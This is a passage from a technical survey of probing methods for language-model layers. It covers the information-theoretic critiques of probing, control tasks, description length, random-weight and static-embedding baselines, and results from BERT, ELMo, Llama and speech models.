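Probing is one way to make this estimate. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that training a probe searches the family for its best predictor, so the probe's average log loss on held-out data estimates H_V(Y|X). Accuracy is a less reliable measure of usable information. In the XOR example, one line reaches 75% accuracy before the block, even though the usable information for logistic probes is zero.

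Pimentel and colleagues used mutual information to question probing itself. If BERT gives every sentence unique vectors, its output contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. They also argued that researchers measuring mutual information should always choose the most accurate probe, however complex.

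An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows how far real probes are from perfect. They trained deep nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech in 11 languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, but the estimate of that information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, it was lower for BERT by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tags. With limited training data, even a deep probe measures how easily it can learn the property. The researchers concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

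Hewitt and colleagues answer that estimating mutual information was never the purpose of probing. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model lays out the information. For a linear family, the hypothesis is that flat boundaries separate the values of the property. This interpretation suits depth profiles, because a rise at one layer then means that the layout fits the hypothesis better there than at the layer before.

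More recently, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to training data. It proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset. Like the earlier work, it explains how processing can be useful despite the data processing inequality by limiting the observer.

### InfoRidge and predictive information by layer

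Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, tried to estimate mutual information at each layer without training a probe. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included family-relation puzzles and commonsense questions. Their method, InfoRidge, estimates what they call predictive information, which is the information that the last token's snapshot contains about the embedding of the correct next token.

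The method starts by rescaling all vectors to length one. For N prompts, it then fills an N-by-N table with the similarities between snapshots, where the similarity of u and v is

exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2)

A second table holds the similarities between the correct next tokens' embeddings, and multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a third. After scaling each table so that its diagonal sums to one, the method computes an entropy S from the table's eigenvalues. The entropy is zero if all the vectors are identical and higher if they are spread out. The estimate is

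S(snapshots) + S(next tokens) − S(product)

The most detailed results are for GPT-2 Small on an arithmetic task. Each number in a sequence is a fixed step above the last, and the count starts over at a limit called the modulus. The model was trained only on modulus 13 and also had to ignore random numbers mixed into the sequence. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by stopping the model after a given layer and taking its prediction at that point.

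| Layer | Estimated predictive information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.259 | 0% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100% | 41.4% |

Here the estimate falls only at the last of the 12 layers. Across the fine-tuned models, it usually peaks before the final few blocks. On the family-relation puzzles, it had no peak in a GPT-2 cut to eight layers and a shallow one in a nine-layer version. When Qwen and Llama wrote news summaries without fine-tuning, the estimate peaked earlier, in the early to middle layers.

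Chang and colleagues call the peak a "generalization ridge" and suggest that later layers shift to memorizing the training data. The table partly supports this, since accuracy on unfamiliar moduli is highest at layer 10. But that accuracy drops 14 points at layer 11, where the estimate is still at its maximum. At layer 12 the estimate falls by more than half, while both accuracies barely change.

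The fall at layer 12 is also unlikely to be a loss of mutual information. If the last snapshot identifies the prompt at every layer, its true mutual information with the next token is the same at every layer. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues raised this problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for earlier estimates, which divided each neuron's output into bins. In the kind of deterministic network they studied, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is either constant or infinite. The binned estimates changed because examples of the same class clustered together.

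The InfoRidge estimate also depends on geometry. If all the snapshots at a layer point in nearly the same direction, the entries in their similarity table are almost equal, and the snapshots' entropy is close to zero. The product table is then almost the same as the next-token table, so the estimate is close to zero too, even though the small remaining differences between snapshots could still determine the right token. Chang and colleagues got the same trend with two other similarity formulas, but those also measure how the vectors are arranged.

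Another of their experiments is better evidence that the last blocks specialize, because it doesn't rely on the estimate. They froze GPT-2 Small's weights and trained only one multiplier per block, which scales what that block adds to the stream. Training the multipliers on unfamiliar moduli raised accuracy on those moduli from 39.3% to 65.4% and lowered it on modulus 13 from 100% to 71.8%. The multipliers for the last blocks were smaller than when they were trained on modulus 13.

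### What a late fall in a linear score can mean

Linear probes score lower on some properties in the last layers of language models. The model may have lost the information, stored it in a format that a linear probe can't read, or obscured it with features of the upcoming output.

A property determined by the prompt is almost never lost in the strict sense, because the activations still identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error. Their algorithm needs the vectors at every position of one layer. It works one position at a time, running the model on candidate tokens to find the one that reproduces the stored vector. They conclude that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing. This is correct in the strict sense, but it is little evidence that later blocks can use the information, since no block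 can run such a search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently. In practice, information is lost when the remaining differences between activations are too small for any reasonable predictor to detect.

Running the XOR example backwards illustrates re-encoding. Suppose a later block computes |a + b| again and subtracts it from the third coordinate. The snapshots return to their original form, and the logistic probe's accuracy falls from 100% back to chance. Both bits are still present, so a small nonlinear probe would classify every case correctly.

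Training a nonlinear probe on the same layer can show whether a linear probe is missing information. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) trained nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to read how a speaker sounds, at 19 layers of four audio-language models where the representation was likely to change format. Their accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probes to 0.4 points above, so the linear probes were not missing anything that a network of this size could find. A gain would have been harder to interpret. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that nonlinear probes extract more information than linear ones about which word is present, but that some of the gain comes from the probe memorizing, which control tasks can expose.

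If a linear probe's accuracy falls and then recovers in later layers, the recovery can rule out information loss without a nonlinear probe. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its own snapshot in models that included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered later before falling again near the end. In a decoder model, a token's identity enters at its own position. Earlier positions only provide context for guessing the token, and later positions are masked. Unless better guessing explains the whole recovery, the identity must have stayed in the snapshots throughout the dip. Rizwan and colleagues describe the dip as "transient re-encoding", although crowding in the middle layers would produce the same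 curve.

Crowding can happen even when the property's own signal doesn't change. In the XOR snapshots with |a + b| as the third coordinate, a late block might add 10 or −10 to that coordinate, depending on which word the model is about to write. The coordinate would then be 10 or −10 when the bits differ, and 12 or −8 when they agree. If the choice of word is unrelated to the bits, a flat boundary can no longer separate the two classes.

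If the block also writes +1 or −1 for the same word on a fourth coordinate, a linear probe can subtract ten times that number and recover a perfect score. Output features therefore lower the best score a linear probe can reach only when no weighted sum can cancel them. When such a sum exists, the probe still has to learn it from its training examples. A probe with too few examples, or too strong a penalty on its weights, may score badly although a good linear solution exists. If more data restores the score, the property was already linearly readable.

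Sometimes only part of a property becomes harder to read in later layers. A word's embedding reveals its most common part of speech, and context settles the ambiguous cases. To separate these contributions, Hewitt and colleagues trained one probe on the embedding together with a later layer's vector and another on the embedding alone, then subtracted the second probe's score from the first's. In RoBERTa, a 12-block model that reads in both directions, ordinary probes showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. The difference in scores showed that only the part available in the embedding faded, while the part from context lasted into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

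## How a curve of probe scores across layers is measured and checked

A depth profile for a 32-block model contains 33 scores. To compare properties or models, researchers usually reduce these scores to one or two numbers, and different summaries can lead to opposite conclusions. The curve can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned about the property, and each reason needs its own check.

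### Summaries of a depth profile

Here are two invented properties in a model with eight blocks. Each has two equally common values, so guessing gives 50%.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on property A (%) | 50 | 52 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 84 |
| Accuracy on property B (%) | 50 | 72 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 87 |

The gain at a layer is its score minus the score one layer earlier. Property A gains 2, 8, 15, 10, 5, 1, −1 and −6 points, and property B gains 22, 8, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The gain-weighted average layer multiplies each layer number l by the gain at that layer, adds up the products and divides by the total gain:

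average layer = sum of l × gain(l) / sum of gain(l)

This gives 79/34, or about 2.3, for property A and 74/37, or 2, for property B.

| Summary | Rule | Property A | Property B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset layer | First layer above 70% | 3 | 1 |
| Peak layer | Layer with the highest score | 6 | 8 |
| Plateau | Layers within 2 points of the peak | 5 to 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Late drop | Peak score minus last score | 7 points | 0 points |
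| Largest gain | Biggest rise between neighboring layers | 15 points, at layer 3 | 22 points, at layer 1 |
| Gain-weighted average layer | Formula above | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Property A comes first by peak layer, but property B comes first by onset layer and by gain-weighted average. B is mostly readable after one block and then improves slowly, so its peak layer is a poor guide to where it became readable. The onset layer depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 88%, A's onset moves to layer 5 and B has no onset layer.

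*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) introduced the gain-weighted average and applied it to probes that receive every layer up to l at once. Each of these probes has all the information of the one before, so the scores rarely fall. Scores from single-layer probes often fall, and a drop near the output moves the average toward the input. For example, property A's average is 2.3, but it would be 3.3 if the score had stayed at 91% after layer 6.

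The gain-weighted average can fail on real profiles. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of wav2vec2-base, a speech model with 12 blocks. For phones, the individual sounds of speech, accuracy averaged over classes rose from 39.9% at layer 0 to a peak of 70.3% at layer 9, then fell to 46.3% at the last layer. The late drop cancels most of the earlier gain, so the formula gives layer −24. For speaker identity, accuracy was 70.4% at layer 3, 45.7% at layer 6 and 94.5% at layer 12. The formula gives 8.4, close to layer 8, where accuracy was only 46.7%.

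Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, use a center of mass instead. They average the layers' relative depths, weighting each layer by how far its score exceeds the lowest layer's score. For the invented accuracies, this gives 0.68 for property A and 0.60 for property B. The result always lies inside the network, but it reflects where a property is readable more than where it becomes readable. In the eight-block model, a property that reached its full score at layer 1 and stayed there would have a center of mass of 0.56, just past the middle.

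Different summaries also give different results on real language models. In BERT-large, which has 24 blocks, Tenney and colleagues found that the gains for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while a probe with access to all layers put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the task order reported by such studies and found no conclusive support for it.

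Small differences between layers may be noise. With 400 test examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is more than the gap between property A's peak and the layers next to it. Testing every layer on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, but the highest of many noisy scores still tends to overestimate that layer's true accuracy.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

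A probe with enough weights and training data can learn almost any task from vectors that identify the examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag.

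Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results for ELMo's first layer show why it matters:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a 10-number bottleneck | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

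The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the plain linear one on real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags, so almost all its extra capacity goes into memorizing. Linear probes also memorize a lot, but a bottleneck reduces this with little loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

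Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% on ELMo's layer 1 to 96.6% on layer 2, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. The reversal comes from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses the word as a clue to its tag. If so, accuracy could decline slightly across layers because words become harder to identify, even if the grammatical information stays equally readable.

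Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks, which give each word a fixed random tag, don't resemble language. Even an ambiguous word like "love" keeps the same tag in every sentence. The best strategy for such a task is to memorize the tags of the training words and guess the most frequent tag for new ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation cannot help a probe predict random tags. Any vector that identifies a word gives a probe the information it needs to look up that word's tag, so the score on random tags depends on the layer as well as the probe.

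A control task is most useful when it tests for a shortcut available in the dataset. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning, copied into another run, will lead to the correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the shuffled control, so they must detect something besides position. The average gap in AUROC was about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B.

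Shuffling labels doesn't measure memorization when each word occurs only once in the data, because the probe is tested on words it wasn't trained on. Tikhomirova and Wulff probed ten models in this way for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, and R-squared on shuffled labels ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity is R-squared on the real labels minus R-squared on the shuffled ones, so a worse score on shuffled labels raises it. As a result, in the five encoder models, which read text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained the best layer in 29.66% of cases by R-squared but in only 7.41% by selectivity.

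### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort it takes to learn a property from a layer. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

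Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both of them train identical probes on the labels sent so far. They use that probe for the next block, then retrain. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

code length = t₁ log₂ K − sum of log₂ p over all later labels

Suppose 1,000 labels have two equally common values, so encoding them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the first 100 labels take 1 bit each and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If the probe stays at chance until it has been trained on 500 examples and then reaches 0.9, the total is 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the property is much easier to learn in the first.

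Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. Its results were similar to those of the online code. The online code is easier to apply to a depth profile because it works with ordinary probes. With Voita and Titov's block sizes, it takes ten fits per layer.

They repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a nonlinear probe:

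| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took about 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher at layer 1 (97.48%) than at layer 2 (97.31%), but another seed reversed the order (97.38% and 97.48%). Code length clearly separated the layers across five seeds.

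ELMo's layer 1 scores best for parts of speech on description length, but layer 2 scores best on selectivity. The rankings differ because anything that makes the tags easier to learn, including word identity, reduces description length, whereas making words easy to identify lowers selectivity. A researcher who wants to know where a property is easiest to read has reason to prefer description length. Selectivity suits the narrower aim of finding out how much the probe could have memorized.

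### Networks with random weights

Some of a probe's score comes from the architecture alone, as with Alain and Bengio's untrained digit classifier. Layers with random weights still mix information from neighboring words into each vector, which can help a probe detect any property that depends on context. Researchers can check for this effect by training the same probes on a network with the same architecture but random weights.

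Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings, randomized everything above them, and probed for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject. Accuracy was 80.9% on the embeddings, 90.3% on the first random layer and 94.0% on the first layer of the trained model. A layer with random weights therefore produced 9.4 of the 13.1 points that the trained layer gained over the embeddings.

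Above the embeddings, the random ELMo network had an almost flat profile. Its variational code length was 103 kilobits at both layers, compared with 80 and 94 for the trained network. The architecture could therefore explain much of the jump from the embeddings to the first layer, but not the difference between the trained layers. ELMo has only two layers and isn't a transformer, so a transformer profile needs its own random baseline at every depth.

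Accuracy alone can make a trained layer look no more useful than a random baseline. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained recurrent network on ELMo's embeddings, and a probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's trained layer 2. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for layer 2, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

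### Labels that the words give away

Sometimes the words in a text are enough to predict its label, and the model's processing adds little. The simplest check is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts. A stronger baseline uses static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it in a large corpus. The researcher averages these vectors over the text and trains a classifier on the averages. The classifier can then handle words that were not in its training examples but are related to words that were.

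Minimal pairs prevent a probe from succeeding just by detecting which words are in a sentence. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so they have the same word counts and the same average embedding. Neither a word-count baseline nor an average-embedding baseline can distinguish them. A probe that correctly identifies which animal did the chasing must therefore use word order, which the model has combined with the words.

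Removing emotion words from a text doesn't remove all the vocabulary cues to its emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested static embeddings on stories by a language model that was told not to name the character's emotion or use direct synonyms. Averaged word vectors still identified the correct emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8.3% for uniform guessing. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or synonym lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.01.

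A weak baseline can exaggerate a model's advantage. On the task of separating descriptions of pain from matched control sentences, the best keyword classifier had an AUROC of 0.73. Static embeddings reached 0.85 to 0.88, and 25 language models, each at its best layer, reached 0.91 to 1.00.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict where places are and when people lived or events happened. They built six datasets. The two largest contain 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. The others cover places in the United States and New York City, release dates of songs, films and books, and publication dates of news headlines.

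Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, saved the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a ridge regression at every layer. R-squared rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then leveled off, and it was higher for larger models. Probes at 60% of Llama-2-70B's depth reached an R-squared of 0.911 for places around the world, 0.835 for year of death and 0.359 for the mostly obscure places in New York. Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons improved these results only slightly or made them worse. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have linear representations of space and time, and that these are "basic ingredients of a world model".

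They also saw that a probe could predict where places are even if the model doesn't represent their coordinates. Suppose the model only records which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could weight each direction by the country's latitude and add them up. It would then put every place at the center of its country, using geographic information from the probe's own weights rather than from the model.

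Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes generalize by holding out one country at a time during probe training. For each target place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position was. Random performance is 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the target's country was held out. The probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned the geography itself and that the probe memorizes the conversion to human coordinates.

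Gurnee and Tegmark noted that earlier studies predicting city locations from word embeddings covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but they didn't test static embeddings on their own data. Barenholtz ran that test on their datasets of world places and historical figures, keeping the original split between training and test data. Averaging the vectors for the words in each name gave an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embeddings.

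Barenholtz also probed Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B at layers 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 19, 20, 24, 28 and 32, and chose the best layer on validation data. For Llama-2-7B, this was layer 24, where R-squared was 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published 0.88 and 0.79. At layer 0, where the vector is just the embedding of the name's last token, R-squared was already 0.49 for latitude, 0.56 for longitude and 0.31 for year of death. Only the rise above these scores can come from the model's blocks. The original curves begin at layer 1, so they don't show the layer 0 scores.

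An averaged word vector can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz added Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The next table compares the representations on the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. The within-country column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average.

| Representation | R-squared, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | R-squared, year of death | Median error (years) |
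|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 |

R-squared is high partly because a probe can score well by sorting places by country and people by century. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and predicting the average year of each person's true century gives 1.00 after rounding. Most of the language models' advantage over static embeddings comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and no representation orders people well within a century.

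Probes predicted less well on held-out continents than on held-out countries. On continents, the probes for every representation predicted coordinates worse than always guessing the average, with an R-squared of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. When whole periods were held out, the R-squared for year of death was −0.11 for GloVe, 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.19 for Llama-2-7B.

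Barenholtz concludes that probe accuracy, even on new names, can't show whether a model represents the world or associations between words. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models. The largest transformer tested in the paper was Llama-2-7B, while the strongest original results came from a model ten times that size.

The re-analysis makes a good case that static embeddings should set the baseline for these curves, but it is less convincing as an explanation of everything above it. Llama-2-7B's median error on places is less than a third of Wikipedia2Vec's, even though Wikipedia2Vec's input identifies which place each name refers to. The century comparison is also weaker than the country comparison, because a century is a rounded year of death. Over a range of nearly 2,800 years, a probe that puts people in the right century has recovered most of the timeline. The failure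 on new continents is evidence against the idea that the probe reads one global map, but it could also come from the probe's conversion to coordinates, which has to extrapolate.

### Scale and effective dimension

Later layers can score differently because their vectors differ in size or shape. Standardizing the vectors at each layer corrects for the growth in length described earlier, but this can also change which layer ranks highest.

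Shape is harder to correct. If a few directions contain most of the variation among snapshots, the layer has a low effective dimension, even though each vector still has thousands of numbers. A common measure is

effective dimension = (sum of variances)² / sum of squared variances

where the variances are those along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation in turn. Four directions with variances 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective dimension of 4. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06. A penalty on the weights mainly suppresses the low-variance directions, so a property stored in one of them can get a low score even when the signal there is clean.

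One check is to reduce every layer to the same number of principal components, computed from the training data, and refit the probes. Barenholtz used 300 components to match the size of the static embeddings. For Llama-2-7B, R-squared fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death, so the model's larger vectors, with 4,096 numbers each, explain little of its advantage over the static embeddings.

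A large drop in the score would have been ambiguous, because the components with the most variance may not contain the property. The result also depends on which score is used. As the number of components increased, the probes predicted the order of places and dates accurately well before they predicted the values accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the order is prominent in the model's own coordinates and that the probe needs more weights to convert it into degrees or years.

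### Correlated properties and the encoding probe

Properties that are correlated in the data are hard to separate. Many words have only one part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be identifying the word instead. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, described earlier, is one remedy. Shen and colleagues instead predict the activations from the properties, and test several properties together.

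Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts a model's activations from known features of the input. For speech, these include acoustic measurements, phones, the speaker, grammatical features and fastText word vectors. The score is the unexplained variance, which is one minus R-squared. They then remove a set of features, refit the regression and measure how much worse it gets:

contribution of a feature = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all features

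Removing one feature at a time measures only the information that the other features lack. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so Shen and colleagues also remove features in groups.

All contributions at a layer are shares of the same variance, which makes them easier to compare than decoding scores. In wav2vec2-base, the probe's best accuracy was 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for phones, but phones accounted for more of the variance in the activations. The contrast was sharper in a version of the model trained to identify speakers, whose top layers contained almost only speaker identity. An ordinary probe could still read phones from those layers with some accuracy, which shows that a property can be readable even if it accounts for a tiny part of the vector.

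Shen and colleagues compared the effects of grammar and word identity in BERT and the speech models. Removing the grammatical features made the predictions worse even when the word vectors remained. They conclude that word identity doesn't fully explain why probes can detect grammar. This result depends on how well fastText's 100-number vectors represent the words. If the vectors miss something about a word that the grammatical features capture, the method attributes it to grammar.

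Removing the word vectors did more damage than removing the grammatical features, but this ranking is less secure because larger feature sets have an advantage. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors in wav2vec2-base from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than comparisons between different features. The method is also observational, so a large contribution doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

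### What a reported profile should state

Other researchers need enough detail to reproduce the curve and judge what it adds to the baselines. A report should give:

- the exact model, the layer numbering, and whether the vectors come before or after normalization
- the token position and the text around it, since Tikhomirova and Wulff found later peaks and more uneven profiles for isolated words than for words in sentences
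- the number of examples and the rule for splitting them, including any groups held out whole
- the type of probe, the preprocessing, and how the researcher chose the penalty at each layer
- the score at every probed layer, including layer 0 if available, with its variation across seeds or data splits
- the scores of the relevant baselines, such as control labels, random weights and static embeddings
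- the definition of each summary, with thresholds fixed in advance, and the data used to select any single layer

Barenholtz recommends describing both the size and the kind of any advantage over static embeddings. For locations, this means reporting both the overall R-squared and how well the probe orders places within a country.

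## What becomes readable in early, middle and late layers

Probes on newer language models support parts of the common summary that early layers process grammar and late layers process meaning. That summary comes largely from research on BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by predicting masked words. In the newer models, a word's identity is usually easiest to read near the input, and the last layer is rarely the best place to read a property of meaning. Results for the layers in between depend on the model, the token position and the exact property.

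### The order of tasks in BERT

Tenney and colleagues used eight labelling tasks:

- part of speech
- constituents, which are phrase types such as noun phrase
- dependencies, the grammatical relations between words
- entities, such as person or organization
- semantic roles, which state who did what to whom
- coreference, whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- proto-roles, which are properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it acted on purpose
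- semantic relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect

BERT was frozen so that training on a task couldn't change its vectors. The classifier received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. The classifier had a hidden layer, which makes it somewhat more powerful than a linear probe.

A separate probe at each layer would miss information that is spread over several layers. Tenney and colleagues therefore gave the classifier a weighted mix of all layers:

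h = γ · (s(0) h(0) + s(1) h(1) + … + s(L) h(L))

The weights s are positive and sum to one, and γ rescales the result. The classifier learns them together with its own parameters, separately for each task. Their center of gravity is the average layer that the classifier uses:

center of gravity = sum of l × s(l)

Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on layers 0, 1 and 2 give a center, or weighted average layer number, of 1.3. In BERT-large, with layers 0 to 24, equal weights give a center of exactly 12. A center near 12 can therefore mean that the classifier relied on the middle layers or that it weighted all layers about equally, so Tenney and colleagues also measured how far the weights were from equal.

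Their other measure was the gain-weighted average layer described earlier, which leaves out whatever the embeddings already solve.

By both measures, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Entities are hard to place in this order. The classifier labeled many of them correctly at layer 1 but kept improving into the higher layers, perhaps because telling an organization from a country takes more context.

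For grammatical tasks, the probes tended to weight a few layers heavily. For proto-roles and semantic relations, the weights were close to equal and the scores rose gradually across nearly all layers, so even in BERT they were not specific to a late stage. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents these kinds of meaning poorly or whether meaning is inherently harder to localize.

The two measures gave the same order but different depths, with the largest gains coming in much earlier layers than the largest weights. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that still improved the score. Typical examples therefore become solvable around the layers with the largest gains, and hard ones around the later layers with the largest weights.

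*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested the order on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, using four tasks and six datasets. Both models roughly followed it, though the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model. A closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging contradicted the idea of a neat pipeline.

### Word identity and inflection in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. They tested for a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

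A word's lemma was easy to read in early layers and became harder to read with depth, while its inflection stayed linearly readable throughout. Inflection is a grammatical property, so this result conflicts with the idea that grammar belongs to one part of the network.

In control tasks with random labels, selectivity for inflection was 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages, so the probes learned a rule that holds across words. Selectivity for lemmas was near zero, meaning the probes learned random labels about as well as real ones. With thousands of lemmas, many of them rare, a probe can do little except memorize which vectors belong to which word. The lemma curve therefore mostly shows how easy it is to tell words apart at each layer.

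The comparison between linear and nonlinear probes is harder to interpret. On lemmas, linear probes scored 0.2 to 0.5 higher than nonlinear ones in every model family, and the gap shrank with depth. The 2025 version of the study had reported the opposite. A network with a hidden layer can closely imitate a linear probe, so a gap this large probably means that the nonlinear probes were hard to train on so many rare classes.

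Li and Subramani also conclude that lemma information becomes "progressively non-linear" in deeper layers. The shrinking gap is weak evidence for this, because the gap would also shrink if both kinds of probe got worse.

They also counted how many principal components it takes to cover half of the variance at a layer. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Numbers per vector | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
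|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 1,024 | 138 | 105 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 | 240 | 35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 | 1 | 9 |

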